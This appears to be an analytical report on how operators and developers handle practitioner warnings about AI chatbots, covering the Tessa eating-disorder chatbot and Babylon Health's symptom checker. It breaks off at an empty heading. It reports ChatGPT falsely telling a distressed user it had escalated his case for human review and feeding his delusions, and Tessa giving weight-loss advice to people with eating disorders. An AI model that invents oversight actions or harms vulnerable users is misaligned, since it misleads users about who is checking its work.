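# Why organizations patch expert warnings about deployed AI systems instead of investigating them

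## What separates a patch from a root-cause investigation

Companies, hospitals and charities use artificial intelligence (AI) systems to answer the public's questions, screen online posts and flag patients who may be getting worse. Sometimes a person with working expertise in the field, such as a doctor or an eating-disorder specialist, sees one of these systems produce a harmful or wrong output and reports it. We call that person a practitioner and the report a warning. The warning goes to the operator, the organization that offers the system to the public or uses it in its own work, or to the developer, the organization that builds or maintains it. One organization can be both.

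A patch stops the reported output without changing what produced it, and it may take only minutes. A root-cause investigation is a search for the conditions that produced the failure, so that changing them prevents other failures with the same origin. It may take weeks and turn up nothing. The results can look alike from outside, because the practitioner who tries the same question again no longer gets the bad answer.

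### Three kinds of system

In older chatbots, staff write every reply in advance, and the software picks one by following a menu or matching keywords. A bad answer means that somebody wrote a bad reply or the software picked the wrong one, and a reviewer can read every reply before launch. Newer chatbots use a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text, to compose each reply word by word. Usually nobody reads the reply before the user does, and the same question can get different answers. The developer steers the model through training, standing instructions and often documents that the software looks up and supplies along with the question. In the case of Tessa, an eating-disorder chatbot, it matters a good deal which design produced a given answer.

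Large social media platforms receive far more posts than their staff can read, so they use content moderation classifiers to score how likely each post is to break a certain rule, such as a ban on nudity. Developers train a classifier on posts that people have already labelled. The platform then sets a threshold, and the software removes posts that score above it, hides them or passes them to a human reviewer. A lower threshold catches more posts that break the rule, but also more that do not. Warnings about classifiers tend to concern a single post. For example, a health educator finds that the platform has taken down a harmless lesson, or a charity finds a dangerous post still up.

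Clinical decision support is software that advises doctors and nurses. One common form uses a patient's record, including pulse, blood tests and age, to calculate a risk score for an event such as sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. When the score passes a threshold, the software alerts a clinician, who decides what to do. Developers usually derive the formula for the score from the records of past patients, who may differ from those in the hospital that later buys the software. The software can fail by missing a patient or, less obviously, by sending so many needless alerts that staff may stop reading them.

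### One bad output and the failures behind it

In all three kinds of system, a developer writes or trains a component once and the software applies it to everybody. An error in that component recurs wherever the same conditions hold, but each user sees only one reply, one post or one patient.

A pharmacy chain runs a chatbot on its website. The software looks up passages in the chain's medicine leaflets, and a language model uses them to write the replies. A pharmacist asks a question that a parent might ask, how much paracetamol a four-year-old can have, and the chatbot gives the adult dose. The pharmacist writes to the chain.

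The instance is the single output, query or decision that a warning names, in this case the question about paracetamol and its answer. Suppose the answer was wrong because of how the software cuts the leaflets into short passages to make them searchable. Where a leaflet sets out doses in a table, the software separates the headings, which give the ages, from the figures below them. The model receives a dose with no age attached and gives it as the answer. The failure class is every input on which the system would fail for that same reason. It includes questions about children's doses of ibuprofen and hay fever tablets, and about reduced doses for the elderly, wherever the leaflet uses a table.

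Failures with the same underlying cause can look unrelated. If a chatbot's source text is cut between the words "do not take with" and the list of drugs underneath, the chatbot will give wrong advice on combining medicines, and a report of that advice will seem unrelated to other errors caused by such cuts. *A review of accident models and incident analysis techniques* (Wong and Pawlicki, 2025) describes the same pattern in radiotherapy, where one flawed training programme can lead to a badly positioned patient on one occasion and a wrongly outlined organ on another. The paper concludes that addressing the underlying condition can achieve more than addressing the errors that staff see.

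The chain's web team could patch the problem with a rule that shows a fixed text sending the parent to a pharmacist whenever a message contains "paracetamol" and "year-old". The pharmacist who repeats the question would get a safe answer, but a parent who writes "toddler" instead of "year-old", or asks about ibuprofen, would still get the adult dose. Restoring one deleted post is the equivalent patch for a moderation classifier, since the classifier will give the next post like it the same score.

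Or the team could switch off all answers about doses that afternoon and show a telephone number instead, while a colleague works out what went wrong. This is containment, a quick step that limits harm during the investigation. Even the keyword rule would count as containment, though it would miss some cases, as long as somebody kept looking for the cause. Containment becomes a patch when the investigation stops, which can happen without anyone deciding to stop it, because nobody is raising the complaint any more and other work is waiting.

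In a root-cause investigation, the team would trace the failure to the cut tables and fix it by keeping each heading with its figures. If the chatbot later failed in the same way, that would be a recurrence.

A wrong output can also be an isolated error. If somebody had mistyped the dose in the paracetamol leaflet, the failure class would cover only questions about that line, and correcting the line would fix it. The pharmacist would see the same wrong answer if the problem were wider, so nobody could tell the two cases apart without investigating further.

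### Correction, corrective action and preventive action

Quality management, the discipline of keeping products and processes up to their requirements, has long had separate terms for fixing a problem and eliminating its cause. The Global Harmonization Task Force, a voluntary group of medical device regulators and manufacturers, adopted these terms from the 2005 edition of ISO 9000, the field's international vocabulary. Its *Guidance on corrective action and preventive action and related QMS processes* (2010) defines a nonconformity as the failure to fulfil a requirement, and a correction as an "action to eliminate a detected nonconformity". A corrective action eliminates the cause of a detected nonconformity so that it does not recur. A preventive action eliminates the cause of a nonconformity that could happen but hasn't yet.

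*Corrective and Preventive Actions*, a training talk by Tartal, an official of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), uses a misspelled word on a slide to distinguish corrections, corrective actions and preventive actions. Retyping the word is a correction. Finding out why misspelled words get into the slides, and adding a spell-check to the way the slides are made, is a corrective action. A colleague who hears of the trouble and starts using a spell-check before any error has appeared is taking a preventive action. At the pharmacy chain, the keyword rule is a correction and the repair to the tables is a corrective action. A rival chain that reads about the case and repairs its own tables before anyone complains has taken a preventive action.

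In these documents, "correction" is a neutral term and broader than "patch". GHTF counts containment as an initial correction, which a manufacturer may have to make before it knows the cause, and adds that different corrections may become necessary once the cause is known. Sometimes a correction is enough. In GHTF's example, a research report lacks a supplier's name and number. If this was a single oversight, the manufacturer fills in the details and only continues monitoring. If several reports have the same gap and staff do not know the procedure well, it fills in what it can and also investigates. Each report has the same fault in either case, so the manufacturer checks other reports to find out which case applies.

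These terms now apply to AI as well. ISO/IEC 42001 (2023), an international standard for AI management, defines corrective action as action to eliminate the causes of a nonconformity and prevent its recurrence. An organization that follows the standard must first control and correct the nonconformity and deal with its consequences. To evaluate whether it needs to eliminate the causes, it must then review the nonconformity, determine what caused it, and determine whether similar ones exist or could occur. Finally, it must take any action needed and review whether that action worked.

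The wording allows an organization to stop at a correction, since it must evaluate only the *need* for more. But determining the causes is part of that evaluation, so the organization should know the cause before it decides not to address it. GHTF's looser order lets the manufacturer weigh the risk and the chance of recurrence before looking for the cause, and then settle for a correction. That seems sensible for a missing supplier number but is harder to defend for a chatbot, because estimating recurrence without any idea of the cause is close to guessing.

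The chatbot can violate a requirement about children's doses even if its operator objects that nobody wrote one down. ISO/IEC define a requirement as a need or expectation that is "stated, generally implied or obligatory", and a parent's expectation of a child's dose is surely implied.

### "Root cause" as shorthand

Specialists in patient safety have largely come to reject the idea, suggested by the phrase "root cause", that a failure has one cause that a careful enough person will find. NHS England's *Guide to responding proportionately to patient safety incidents* (2022) tells hospitals to explore several contributory factors instead of trying to uncover a root cause, because root cause analysis, whatever its designers intended, has led to simple chains of cause and effect. Wong and Pawlicki call the habit of searching for a single cause or a very short list "root cause seduction", and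 they add that many analyses stop at a human error without examining what lay behind it.

Figures from completed investigations partly support this. *Do patient safety incident investigations align with systems thinking?* covers 300 investigations that named 923 contributing factors, an average of about three each. However, 23% of the investigations named none, and when the researchers sorted the factors by level, almost half of the entries concerned individual people. The count includes only the factors that investigators recorded, and there may have been others.

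The pharmacy chatbot's failure has several causes too. The software split tables badly, which did no harm until the chain redesigned its leaflets and moved the doses from sentences into tables. Nobody told the web team about the redesign, and the tests before launch contained no question about a child. A change to any one of these might have made the pharmacist's letter unnecessary, but the changes differ in scope. Fixing how the software splits tables prevents this class of failure, while adding questions about children to the tests would also catch some failures unrelated to tables.

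From here on, "root cause" therefore means the condition or conditions that, if changed, would prevent this class of failure. This report keeps the term partly because it is in common use and partly because the objections to it are weaker for software than for hospital care. A developer who suspects the tables can restore the headings, ask the question again and see what happens, whereas no one can rerun the events that led to a patient's death. Organizational causes, such as the missing message about the redesign, cannot be tested this way either, so the critics' objections apply fully to them.

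When a problem has several causes, investigators also have to decide when to stop looking. GHTF warns against ending an investigation too early but recommends setting an end point, because an exhaustive search can delay the repair. Its rule of thumb is that if removing the causes found so far would correct 80% of the effects, the investigators have probably found the causes that matter.

### Five tests

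The following questions are this report's working criteria for telling a patch from a root-cause investigation. They borrow from the standards, but no standards body has issued them in this form.

1. *Did anyone reproduce the failure and vary it?* To reproduce it is to put the same input to the same version of the system and get the same fault. With generated text this may take many attempts, and one good answer proves little. To vary it is to change one thing at a time: another medicine, another age, other words. An hour of this at the pharmacy chain could show that ibuprofen fails as well and that medicines with doses in plain sentences do not. Without it nobody knows how large the failure class is.

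2. *Did anyone name a cause that predicts other failures?* "The model made a mistake" fits every bad answer and so points to none in particular. "The tables lose their headings" tells the team which leaflets to try next and which should be safe, and the team can find out that it is wrong. Tartal recalls seeing, as an auditor, companies that gave staff training as their corrective action over and over, and doubting how much they had investigated. A developer that answers every warning by saying it has improved the model invites the same doubt.

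3. *Did the change act on that cause?* A good investigation can still end in a patch. The team finds the cut tables, learns that mending them will take a month, ships the keyword rule and moves on. Before a manufacturer puts a change in place, GHTF would have it ask whether the change eliminates the identified cause and whether it covers all the affected products. The keyword rule fails on both counts.

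4. *Did anyone test the fix on cases outside the report?* The reported question is the one case that a patch and a real repair both pass, so success there cannot tell them apart. The useful cases are those that the named cause says should have failed before. Some ordinary questions that used to work belong in the test too, since a fix can do damage of its own, as when the spell-check in Tartal's example starts changing words that were right.

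5. *Did the organization tell the reporter, and others who needed to know, what it found?* The pharmacist is well placed to notice that a repair has missed something, but only after hearing what the repair was. Parents who have already received an adult dose need the news more urgently. The optional controls that ISO/IEC list include a channel through which outsiders can report adverse impacts and a plan for communicating incidents to users. Neither obliges anyone to write back to the person who sent the warning. Nor did the US device rule in force until February 2026, as Tartal (2014), in *Corrective and Preventive Action Basics*, summarizes it: information about a problem had to reach those directly responsible for quality, and management.

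Where the law does not require an investigation, a "no" to one of these questions is not always a failing, because an organization has limited staff and many complaints. NHS England advises that when earlier investigations have explained a type of incident well, and improvements aimed at its causes are under way and monitored, effort is better spent on those improvements than on another investigation. If the pharmacy chain already knows its tables are faulty and is halfway through fixing them, it can reasonably respond to the next pharmacist's letter with a keyword rule. It should then be able to produce the earlier investigation if asked.

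## Three warnings about one eating-disorder chatbot

Between October 2022 and May 2023, people three times reported bad answers from Tessa, a chatbot on the website of the National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), a US charity. The first two times, the answer was soon gone and Tessa stayed online. The third time, NEDA took Tessa down. Most public information about the case comes from what NEDA, its software supplier and the original researchers told reporters in the following weeks, and their accounts conflict on several points.

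### A scripted programme and its trial

Tessa was meant to replace a human guide. Psychologists at Washington University in St. Louis, Stanford and other universities had an online course for preventing eating disorders. It worked better when a person guided users through it, but guides cost money. According to KFF Health News' *What Does a Chatbot Know About Eating Disorders?*, NEDA began funding a chatbot version in 2018. *The Challenges in Designing a Prevention Chatbot for Eating Disorders* (Chan, Fitzsimmons-Craft and colleagues, 2022) describes an introduction and eight text conversations, on subjects such as exercise and healthy eating, for women aged 18 to 30 who were at risk. The team wrote the replies in advance, and the chatbot ran on the platform of X2AI, a company that later became Cass.

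Tessa's replies were scripted, but some still went wrong. When Tessa asked for a small healthy-eating goal, one user typed "Don't eat", and Tessa responded with a stock line that included "pat yourself on the back for doing this hard work". The team found such exchanges by reading transcripts. Every month from December 2019 to May 2020, seven reviewers divided up the conversations, which contained 52,129 user comments in all. The reading took at most 60 hours, and the team discussed the transcripts in eight one-hour meetings. Chan and colleagues advised continuing these reviews even after a programme was "finalized", since any later change could introduce new faults.

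One fault the researchers found came from outside their scripts. When a user wrote that negative talk about her body was only "hurting myself", X2AI's platform-wide crisis module asked her about suicide. The team kept the module in case of a real emergency but switched off other platform functions that the programme did not need. So by 2020 the researchers knew that text they had not written could reach Tessa's users through X2AI's platform.

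*Effectiveness of a chatbot for eating disorders prevention* (2021) reports a trial in which researchers randomly assigned 700 high-risk women to the chatbot or to a waiting list and followed them for six months. Concern about weight and shape fell more in the chatbot group, by about a fifth of a standard deviation at both three and six months (d = −0.20 and −0.19), which is conventionally a small effect. Overall eating disorder symptoms also fell more at three months (d = −0.29), but not at six. The researchers found no difference between the groups in depression, anxiety or how far the women had adopted thinness as an ideal. The most encouraging result was that the odds of remaining free of an eating disorder at six months were about twice as high with the chatbot (odds ratio 2.13, 95% confidence interval 1.26 to 3.59).

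The trial compared Tessa with a waiting list, which is easy to beat, so it cannot show whether Tessa did better than, say, a good leaflet. More importantly for what came later, the women in the trial used the scripted programme, so their results are not evidence about anything Cass added afterwards.

### The launch and the upgrade

NEDA put Tessa on its website in February 2022 for visitors who were at risk of an eating disorder but did not already have one. NEDA was the operator. Cass was the developer, maintaining the system and running the software free of charge. The people who had written the programme belonged to neither organization. By May 2023 Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, the psychologist who had helped lead the research team, was no longer involved in Tessa's development, according to The Wall Street Journal's *A Chatbot Was Designed to Help Prevent Eating Disorders* (2023).

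Later in 2022 Cass gave Tessa the ability to compose its own answers. In Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023), Michiel Rauws, Cass's chief executive, said this was part of a "systems upgrade" that included an "enhanced question and answer feature" built on generative AI. He said in The Wall Street Journal's *How a Chatbot Went Rogue* (2023) that the feature drew only on authoritative sources and that its answers carried disclaimers.

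The main dispute is whether NEDA knew about the change. Rauws says it was part of NEDA's contract. Liz Thompson, NEDA's chief executive, says that Cass never told the charity about it and that NEDA would not have approved it. NEDA's statements at the time fit Thompson's account. In late May 2023, days before the weight-loss advice became public, a NEDA spokesperson told the reporter for Vice's *Eating Disorder Helpline Fires Staff, Transitions to Chatbot After Unionization* (2023) that Tessa was "a rule-based, guided conversation" that followed "predetermined pathways". Saying this to a journalist would have been reckless if the spokesperson had known otherwise. Both accounts could still be true, because a contract can allow a supplier to upgrade its software without requiring it to announce each upgrade. Neither side has shown reporters the relevant clause.

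### October 2022: healthy snacks

The first warning came from Monika Ostroff, who ran another charity, the Multi-Service Eating Disorders Association in Massachusetts. Her screenshots showed Tessa recommending "healthy" snacks such as fruit "instead of an unhealthy snack like a bag of chips". Ostroff saw in this advice the mentality of "diet culture", which specialists try to keep away from people at risk, though most people would find the advice unremarkable. She concluded that NEDA had either written the text or released the chatbot without testing it.

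NEDA passed the screenshots on, and the wording soon disappeared. Rauws later said that when users pointed out flaws, Cass could fix them in less than an hour. An hour is enough time to delete a sentence, but probably not to find out how it got there and what else was added with it. Neither organization has said that it looked into this in 2022.

They also disagree about where the sentence came from. Rauws says it was "pre-scripted language, and not related to generative AI". Fitzsimmons-Craft says her team did not write it or include it in the programme they designed. Both could be right if somebody else wrote the script. The crisis module shows one way Cass's own text could have reached users, and Ostroff suspected NEDA, but no public evidence identifies the author. *Preventing Another Tessa* (Reddy and Reddy, 2025) blames scripts from the vendor for some of Tessa's behaviour but gives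 no source for the claim.

NEDA seems to have forgotten this warning. In the first days of the scandal, Thompson told The Wall Street Journal that 5,200 people had used Tessa before that weekend and that NEDA had received no complaints. She may have meant complaints about weight-loss advice, since VentureBeat's *Eating disorder response chatbot taken offline following accusations of harm* (2023) quotes her as saying only that NEDA "hadn't seen anything like that". But someone at NEDA had handled a specialist's complaint about food advice seven months earlier.

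### Early 2023: an answer that nobody will describe

Almost everything known about the second warning comes from Rauws. He told Michigan Public that NEDA notified Cass early in 2023 that an answer from the question-and-answer feature fell outside the charity's guidelines. He said the answer "was addressed right away" but declined to say what it was, citing a user's privacy. Thompson said she did not know which incident he meant.

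If Rauws is right, somebody at NEDA read an AI-generated answer and objected to it months before the public failure. That person may not have realized the answer was generated, because generated sentences look like scripted ones. But if NEDA had asked Cass which script the answer came from, it would have learned that there was no script and would have found out about the upgrade. So the second warning was probably a better opportunity than the first, although the evidence for that warning is much weaker.

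### May 2023: weight-loss advice

In March 2023 NEDA told the staff of its telephone and online helpline that it would close. Its board chair spoke of "a transition to Tessa", but NEDA later denied that the chatbot was a replacement. The news drew attention to Tessa, and Sharon Maxwell, a consultant in the eating-disorder field who had struggled with an eating disorder for years, decided to try it.

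Maxwell asked Tessa for healthy eating tips. She then asked whether she could lose weight safely without engaging her eating disorder, according to Upworthy Science's *Can AI chatbots help with eating disorders?*, and Tessa said yes. Over a 35-minute exchange, it recommended losing one to two pounds a week, eating 500 to 1,000 fewer calories a day than she burned, and weighing herself daily. Doctors might give such advice to a patient who needs to lose weight for health reasons, but for someone with anorexia it amounts to encouraging the illness. Tessa's first reply had also contained the phrase "AI-powered chatbot", which seemed inconsistent with what NEDA was telling the press.

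Maxwell posted about the exchange on Instagram on 29 May. NEDA's vice president for communications commented "this is a flat out lie", according to The Daily Dot's *‘This robot causes harm’* (2023). The vice president then asked for screenshots and, by Maxwell's account, deleted the comments after receiving them. Meanwhile, Alexis Conason, a psychologist who treats eating disorders, got similar advice from Tessa after telling it that she had an eating disorder and that her therapist had advised against losing weight. NEDA took Tessa down on 30 May, less than a day after Maxwell sent the screenshots.

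NEDA contained the problem quickly by taking Tessa offline, but the explanations kept changing. Thompson first told The Daily Dot that Tessa was an "algorithmic program", not a highly functional AI system, and that it would stay offline until NEDA could fix the "bug" and its "triggers". HuffPost's *The National Eating Disorders Association Disabled Its Chatbot* (2023) then quoted Thompson relaying Cass's report that "bad actors" had tried to trick the chatbot during a 600% surge in traffic. An attack cannot explain the answers Maxwell and Conason received, though some people may well have tried to trick it. Maxwell had put her questions to doctors and dietitians for years, and Conason wrote the sort of thing her own patients say.

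Thompson also said that only 0.1% of the weekend's 25,000 messages, about 25, had been harmful. The 25,000 included messages that had nothing to do with weight, so the percentage does not show how often people who asked about losing weight got dangerous advice. Several of the 25 could also have come from a single long conversation like Maxwell's.

Fitzsimmons-Craft, one of the researchers, told WIRED for *An Eating Disorder Chatbot Is Suspended for Giving Harmful Advice* (2023) that she did not know how the advice had got into Tessa. After reading Maxwell's exchange, she suspected a bug or "a feature turned on" that let Tessa behave like ChatGPT, according to WMAR's *Chatbot intended to help people with eating disorders turns 'harmful'*. Rauws, who at first had not said whether Tessa had generative features, then confirmed that it did.

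### One cause or several

By Cass's account, somebody had written the snack advice in advance, whereas a generative model composed the later answers, so the three warnings did not all stem from one fault. An engineer who traced Ostroff's screenshot to its source would have found a line in a script. Deleting that line would have stopped the snack advice for good but left the generative feature untouched, if Cass had installed it by then. The removal in October 2022 may therefore have fully fixed the snack advice without preventing what came later.

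Published research disagrees about whether Tessa used generative AI. *From Symptoms to Systems* (2025) repeats NEDA's account that the supplier introduced generative AI without the charity's knowledge. Reddy and Reddy call Tessa "a scripted flow" and not a generative chatbot, which contradicts the head of the company that ran it. *Ethical Challenges in AI Approaches to Eating Disorders* argues that Tessa was never truly rule-based, because the original version already used an AI algorithm. Chan and colleagues did call their design a hybrid, but that algorithm judged whether a user's message was positive or negative so that Tessa could choose from replies the team had written. It could pick the wrong reply, but it could not have written a plan for eating 1,000 fewer calories a day.

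The three failures may share an organizational cause. Text reached users on NEDA's website without approval from anyone who understood eating disorders, and the software changed without NEDA understanding the change. The researchers had once read transcripts every month, but nothing that NEDA, Cass or the researchers told reporters suggests that anyone kept doing so after the launch, or that any one person had to approve new content or features before they went live. Each organization could assume that another was responsible for these checks.

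Like a technical explanation, this one holds only if changing the condition would have prevented the failures. It probably would have prevented the upgrade, if Thompson is right that NEDA would have refused it. It is less certain that it would have prevented the snack advice, because the original programme had a whole conversation about healthy eating, and a tired reviewer might have let a line about fruit and chips through. NEDA may also have approved the upgrade by signing a contract that covered it, without anyone at the charity considering what it meant for Tessa. In that case, a sign-off rule would have helped only if the person signing knew what to look for.

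### The question to ask in October 2022

When Ostroff's screenshots arrived, NEDA could have asked Cass and the researchers who wrote the sentence and who approved it before users saw it. That would have taken an email or two. Fitzsimmons-Craft would presumably have said, as she did in 2023, that the sentence was not her team's. NEDA would then have known that Tessa contained food advice from outside the programme the researchers had tested, and the obvious next step would have been to ask Cass what else it contained and what had changed since February.

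How much that would have revealed depends on the date of the upgrade, which Cass has not made public. Rauws and The Wall Street Journal place it in 2022, after the February launch, but neither gives the month. If the upgrade came before October, NEDA could have learned of the generative feature from the answer, seven months before Maxwell found it. If it came later, NEDA would have learned only that nobody was checking new content, which would still have been a reason to insist on hearing about the next change.

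NEDA also had reasons not to ask. It believed, as the researchers did, that Tessa could produce only approved text, so one clumsy line would have looked like an editing error. The service was free, the helpline was overwhelmed, and the supplier had dealt with the complaint promptly. But that belief needed checking, and comparing Ostroff's screenshots with the original scripts would have provided evidence against it.

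After the shutdown, NEDA promised something close to that comparison. Thompson told The Wall Street Journal that Tessa would stay offline until the charity and the researchers had revalidated all of its content, and a spokesperson told Upworthy Science that it would return only with "the rule-based approach as it was designed". WashU's *Eating disorder chat tool could improve access to care* (2025) says the newer chatbot from Fitzsimmons-Craft's group is also rule-based, a closed system with conversations written by experts, and that another company, Wysa, will host it. A return to scripts would remove the feature behind the second and third warnings, but it would not by itself prevent another case like Ostroff's, since by Cass's account the snack advice was scripted too.

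## Receiving the warning and weighing the expert's judgement

Monika Ostroff's screenshots of Tessa's snack advice reached people who could act on them. Other warnings get no further than an automatic reply or a support desk. Sometimes the right people receive a warning but largely discount it, because they distrust the sender or have figures that seem to prove the sender wrong.

### What a usable report contains

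The recipient of a warning has to reproduce the failure and judge how serious it is, but many reporting forms collect too little information for that. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI faults, run by developers, security bodies and public databases, and consulted 49 experts from 32 organizations. The forms had between 7 and 53 fields. Long forms discourage people from reporting, but short ones omit details that engineers need. To repair a fault, developers need to know the model, its version, how the user reached it (such as through a website or another company's product) and where the user was, since laws differ by location. Most of the forms asked only for the model's name or left the other details to a free-text box.

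A pharmacist who gets a wrong dose from a chatbot on a pharmacy's website can't see a version number, but can note the date and time, which may let the developer work out the version. The pharmacist can also copy the whole conversation, since earlier messages may have affected the answer. It also helps to include the correct dose and its source, who might be harmed, and how many attempts produced the fault. Trying a few rewordings of the question is useful too, though searching fully for variants is the developer's job. Recipients told Longpre and colleagues that they urgently need to know whether the reporter has already gone public, yet only two of the 12 forms included that question.

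It helps when practitioners separate what they saw from what they think caused it. Ostroff's screenshots showed what Tessa had said, but Ostroff's explanation of why Tessa said it was a guess. An employee who knew the guess was wrong might have dismissed the screenshots too.

FLARE-AI is a working form that builds on the standard flaw reports Longpre and others proposed in 2025. It accepts every kind of fault, from security holes to harmful advice. The reporter first answers three yes-or-no questions: whether the fault has already harmed anyone, whether someone could use it maliciously, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If the last answer is yes, the form ends the report and directs the reporter to the authorities, because possessing such material can be a crime even if it is kept as evidence. Otherwise, six answers are required and the rest are optional. The software then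 produces a standard report that the reporter can keep or send to several developers and databases at once.

Longpre and colleagues have not yet measured whether the form leads to more reports or faster repairs. They consulted mainly AI developers, universities, security bodies and incident databases, but no hospitals or patient charities, so the form may suit security researchers better than dietitians.

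### Where to send it

If the operator and the developer are different organizations, both need the warning. NEDA, which operated the Tessa chatbot, could take it offline but needed the developer, Cass, to find out how a sentence had got into the software. Cass had no expertise in eating disorders.

Developers set up many of their reporting channels for security researchers, but a practitioner may need to report another kind of fault, such as a wrong drug dose. OpenAI has separate forms for security problems and harmful content, and Google also handles complaints about content separately from its security programme. A practitioner who picks the security form may hear only that the problem is out of scope. A lack of anonymity can also be an obstacle, for example to a nurse who wants to report software that the hospital has just bought. Only three of the 12 systems in the survey accept anonymous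 reports.

The AI Incident Database is a public collection that accepts reports about any company's system. It can't repair anything, but its entries are dated, and other people with the same problem can read them. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers publish the reports they receive or share them with competitors whose models may have the same fault.

Software that gives medical advice may also have a regulator, which in the UK is the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), the body that oversees medical devices. Few professionals seem to report symptom-checking apps to it. The MHRA counted fewer than five such reports from health professionals when it answered a freedom of information request for records from January 2020 onwards. The apps may have caused little trouble, or doctors may not think to report a chatbot to a medical device regulator.

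### A report that ChatGPT claimed to have filed

In May 2025, a user named Allan Brooks came out of nearly a month of conversation in which ChatGPT had persuaded him that he had found critical weaknesses in the internet and that the fate of the world depended on him. Steven Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, later went through more than a million words of the transcripts. *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (Adler, 2025) recounts that Brooks told the chatbot that OpenAI needed to know about this. ChatGPT replied that it would escalate the conversation internally, and some hours later said that the conversation was awaiting human review as a "high-severity incident". Both claims were false. OpenAI confirmed to Adler that ChatGPT cannot trigger a human review or see whether any automatic flag exists.

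Brooks then wrote to OpenAI's support team, described severe psychological harm and offered the transcripts. After some automated messages, he received instructions for changing what ChatGPT called him and remembered about him. He objected and asked for the trust and safety or legal team. Support replied that chatbots sometimes make things up and encouraged him to press the thumbs-down button on bad answers. He tried a third time, attaching files of excerpts, and got no better response. Adler acknowledges that OpenAI receives an enormous number of messages and many of its support staff are not equipped to help users in crisis.

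Each reply would have suited a common complaint. Whoever or whatever sorted Brooks's messages put them in the nearest familiar category, so a report about how the system treats people became a request for help with one account. Brooks was a user, but a psychiatrist writing about a patient could easily have ended up in the same queue. It is safer to ask for a reference number and the name of the team handling the report than to rely on a chatbot's statement that it has passed the report on.

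### Babylon Health and @DrMurphy11

Babylon Health, a London company, ran a chatbot that asked people about their symptoms and suggested what might be wrong and how soon they should seek help. It also ran GP at Hand, a digital doctors' practice within the National Health Service (NHS). According to MedCity News, the company raised $550 million in 2019, and its chatbot counted as a Class 1 medical device, the low-risk category that includes canes.

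David Watkins, a cancer specialist at the Royal Marsden hospital, began raising concerns about Babylon's chatbot in 2017 and posted his tests on Twitter as @DrMurphy11. He tested it with made-up patients, some with colds and others with "red flag" symptoms, which should make a doctor suspect an emergency. By May 2018 he considered the flaws critical. He asked for a meeting with Babylon and the regulators, but nobody acknowledged the request, according to his account in Pulse's *Babylon launches 'troll' attack on doctor who tested AI app*. In February 2019 he wrote to the MHRA again. It replied in August, but he still felt that nobody was taking the steps needed to protect patients. He had also been sending his findings to the Care Quality Commission, which inspects health services in England, according to Telecare Aware's *Babylon Health fires back at critic @DrMurphy11*.

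Watkins's main concern was chest pain. In one test, a 67-year-old smoker reported pain in the centre of the chest, and the chatbot suggested gastritis (an inflamed stomach lining) or a sickle cell crisis (a complication of an inherited blood disorder). When Watkins demonstrated a similar case on the BBC programme *Newsnight* in February 2020, the chatbot advised seeing a family doctor within six hours. Amitava Banerjee, a cardiologist, confirmed on the programme that a heart attack was far more likely. Watkins said that some of the basic flaws he had reported in 2017 remained.

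Watkins gave up his anonymity at a Royal Society of Medicine event on 24 February. The same day, Babylon issued a statement accusing him of "2,400 Twitter troll tests", according to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI chatbot startup Babylon Health attacks physician for '2,400 Twitter troll tests'*. Babylon said he had raised concerns about fewer than 100 of the tests. It said a panel of its senior clinicians had investigated each concern and found that nearly all were misrepresentations or his own mistakes, apart from 20 "genuine errors", which the company had fixed immediately. Lovett's *Chatbot Babylon fires back at Twitter critic* reports that Babylon also published details of his searches, which drew criticism on privacy grounds.

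Besides insulting Watkins, Babylon said that it had repeatedly invited him to test the system and meet its doctors, and that he had refused. It challenged him to publish all his tests for independent experts to assess. Digital Health News' *Babylon Health tries to rubbish noted Twitter critic as ‘troll’* (2020) also quotes its claim that people had used its AI millions of times without "one single patient" reporting harm. On *Newsnight*, its clinical innovation director, Keith Grimes, said that the chatbot gave safe information that let patients seek help in time, and the company pointed out that the NHS had validated the technology.

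The record of harm is weaker evidence than it sounds, because someone whose heart attack the chatbot missed might not connect it with the chatbot's advice, or might not survive to complain. The NHS check is more relevant. Before a trial in the NHS's telephone advice service, staff tested the app on every serious incident reported in the trial area, and it gave appropriate advice each time. But IE CGC's *Case Study 1 Babylon Health* notes that further details do not appear to be public, so outsiders can't tell how many incidents there were or whether any involved chest pain.

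Babylon and Watkins each say they asked for a meeting and the other did not take it up. They may be talking about different years, and a doctor who posts anonymously can't visit a company's office and stay anonymous. An independent analysis was a good idea, but Babylon asked Watkins to publish everything when it had published no peer-reviewed study of its own triage system. According to MedCity News, it also did not confirm which 20 errors it had fixed. Without that list, outsiders can't tell whether the chest-pain answers were among them, or whether the company fixed an underlying cause or 20 separate outputs.

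Watkins was more worried about clinicians inside the company. He told TechCrunch that they would think twice about raising a concern after seeing what happened to him. There is no public evidence that this happened, but it would be hard to detect because the result would be an absence of complaints.

### Twenty errors out of how many?

According to Becker's Hospital Review, Babylon calculated an error rate of about 0.8%, or 20 errors in 2,400 tests. Watkins called the company's claims "absolute nonsense". He said he had completed closer to 800 or 900 full run-throughs, many of them repeats to confirm a problem, check whether Babylon had fixed it or record it for Twitter. He estimated that about a third had gone wrong.

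| Errors counted | Divided by | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 20 that Babylon accepted | 2,400 tests (Babylon's count) | 0.8% |
| 20 that Babylon accepted | about 100 concerns | 20% |
| 20 that Babylon accepted | 800 to 900 run-throughs (Watkins's count) | 2.2% to 2.5% |
| All that Watkins considered faulty | 800 to 900 run-throughs | about a third |

The 0.8% rate depends mostly on the cases Watkins chose to enter. If he had entered another 2,400 head colds and received sensible advice each time, the rate would have halved even though the system had still given the same dangerous answers.

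The 20% is the share of Watkins's complaints that Babylon itself judged to be right, so by the company's own account at least one in five identified a real error in a medical product. Most organizations should be glad of a volunteer with that record. The journalist Christina Farr made a similar point in a tweet that Pulse quotes, saying that Babylon was calling a critic a troll for finding problems it had then fixed.

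Watkins's own figure has the opposite weakness from Babylon's. Because he was looking for failures, he chose cases likely to fail and repeated the ones that did. A third of 800 or 900 runs is roughly 270 to 300 faulty ones, which could fit with fewer than 100 concerns if he ran each faulty case about three times.

None of these percentages measures how often the chatbot fails in use. Measuring that would require doctors outside the company to judge its advice in a random sample of real patients' sessions. Even then, an overall rate could hide the danger. As a hypothetical example, suppose 200 of 100,000 users are having a heart attack and the chatbot misses half of them. This fault would produce an overall error rate of only 0.1%, but a rate of 50% among people having heart attacks. Watkins's complaint was about the rate among people having heart attacks, while Babylon's reply addressed something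 closer to the overall rate.

### The regulator's letter

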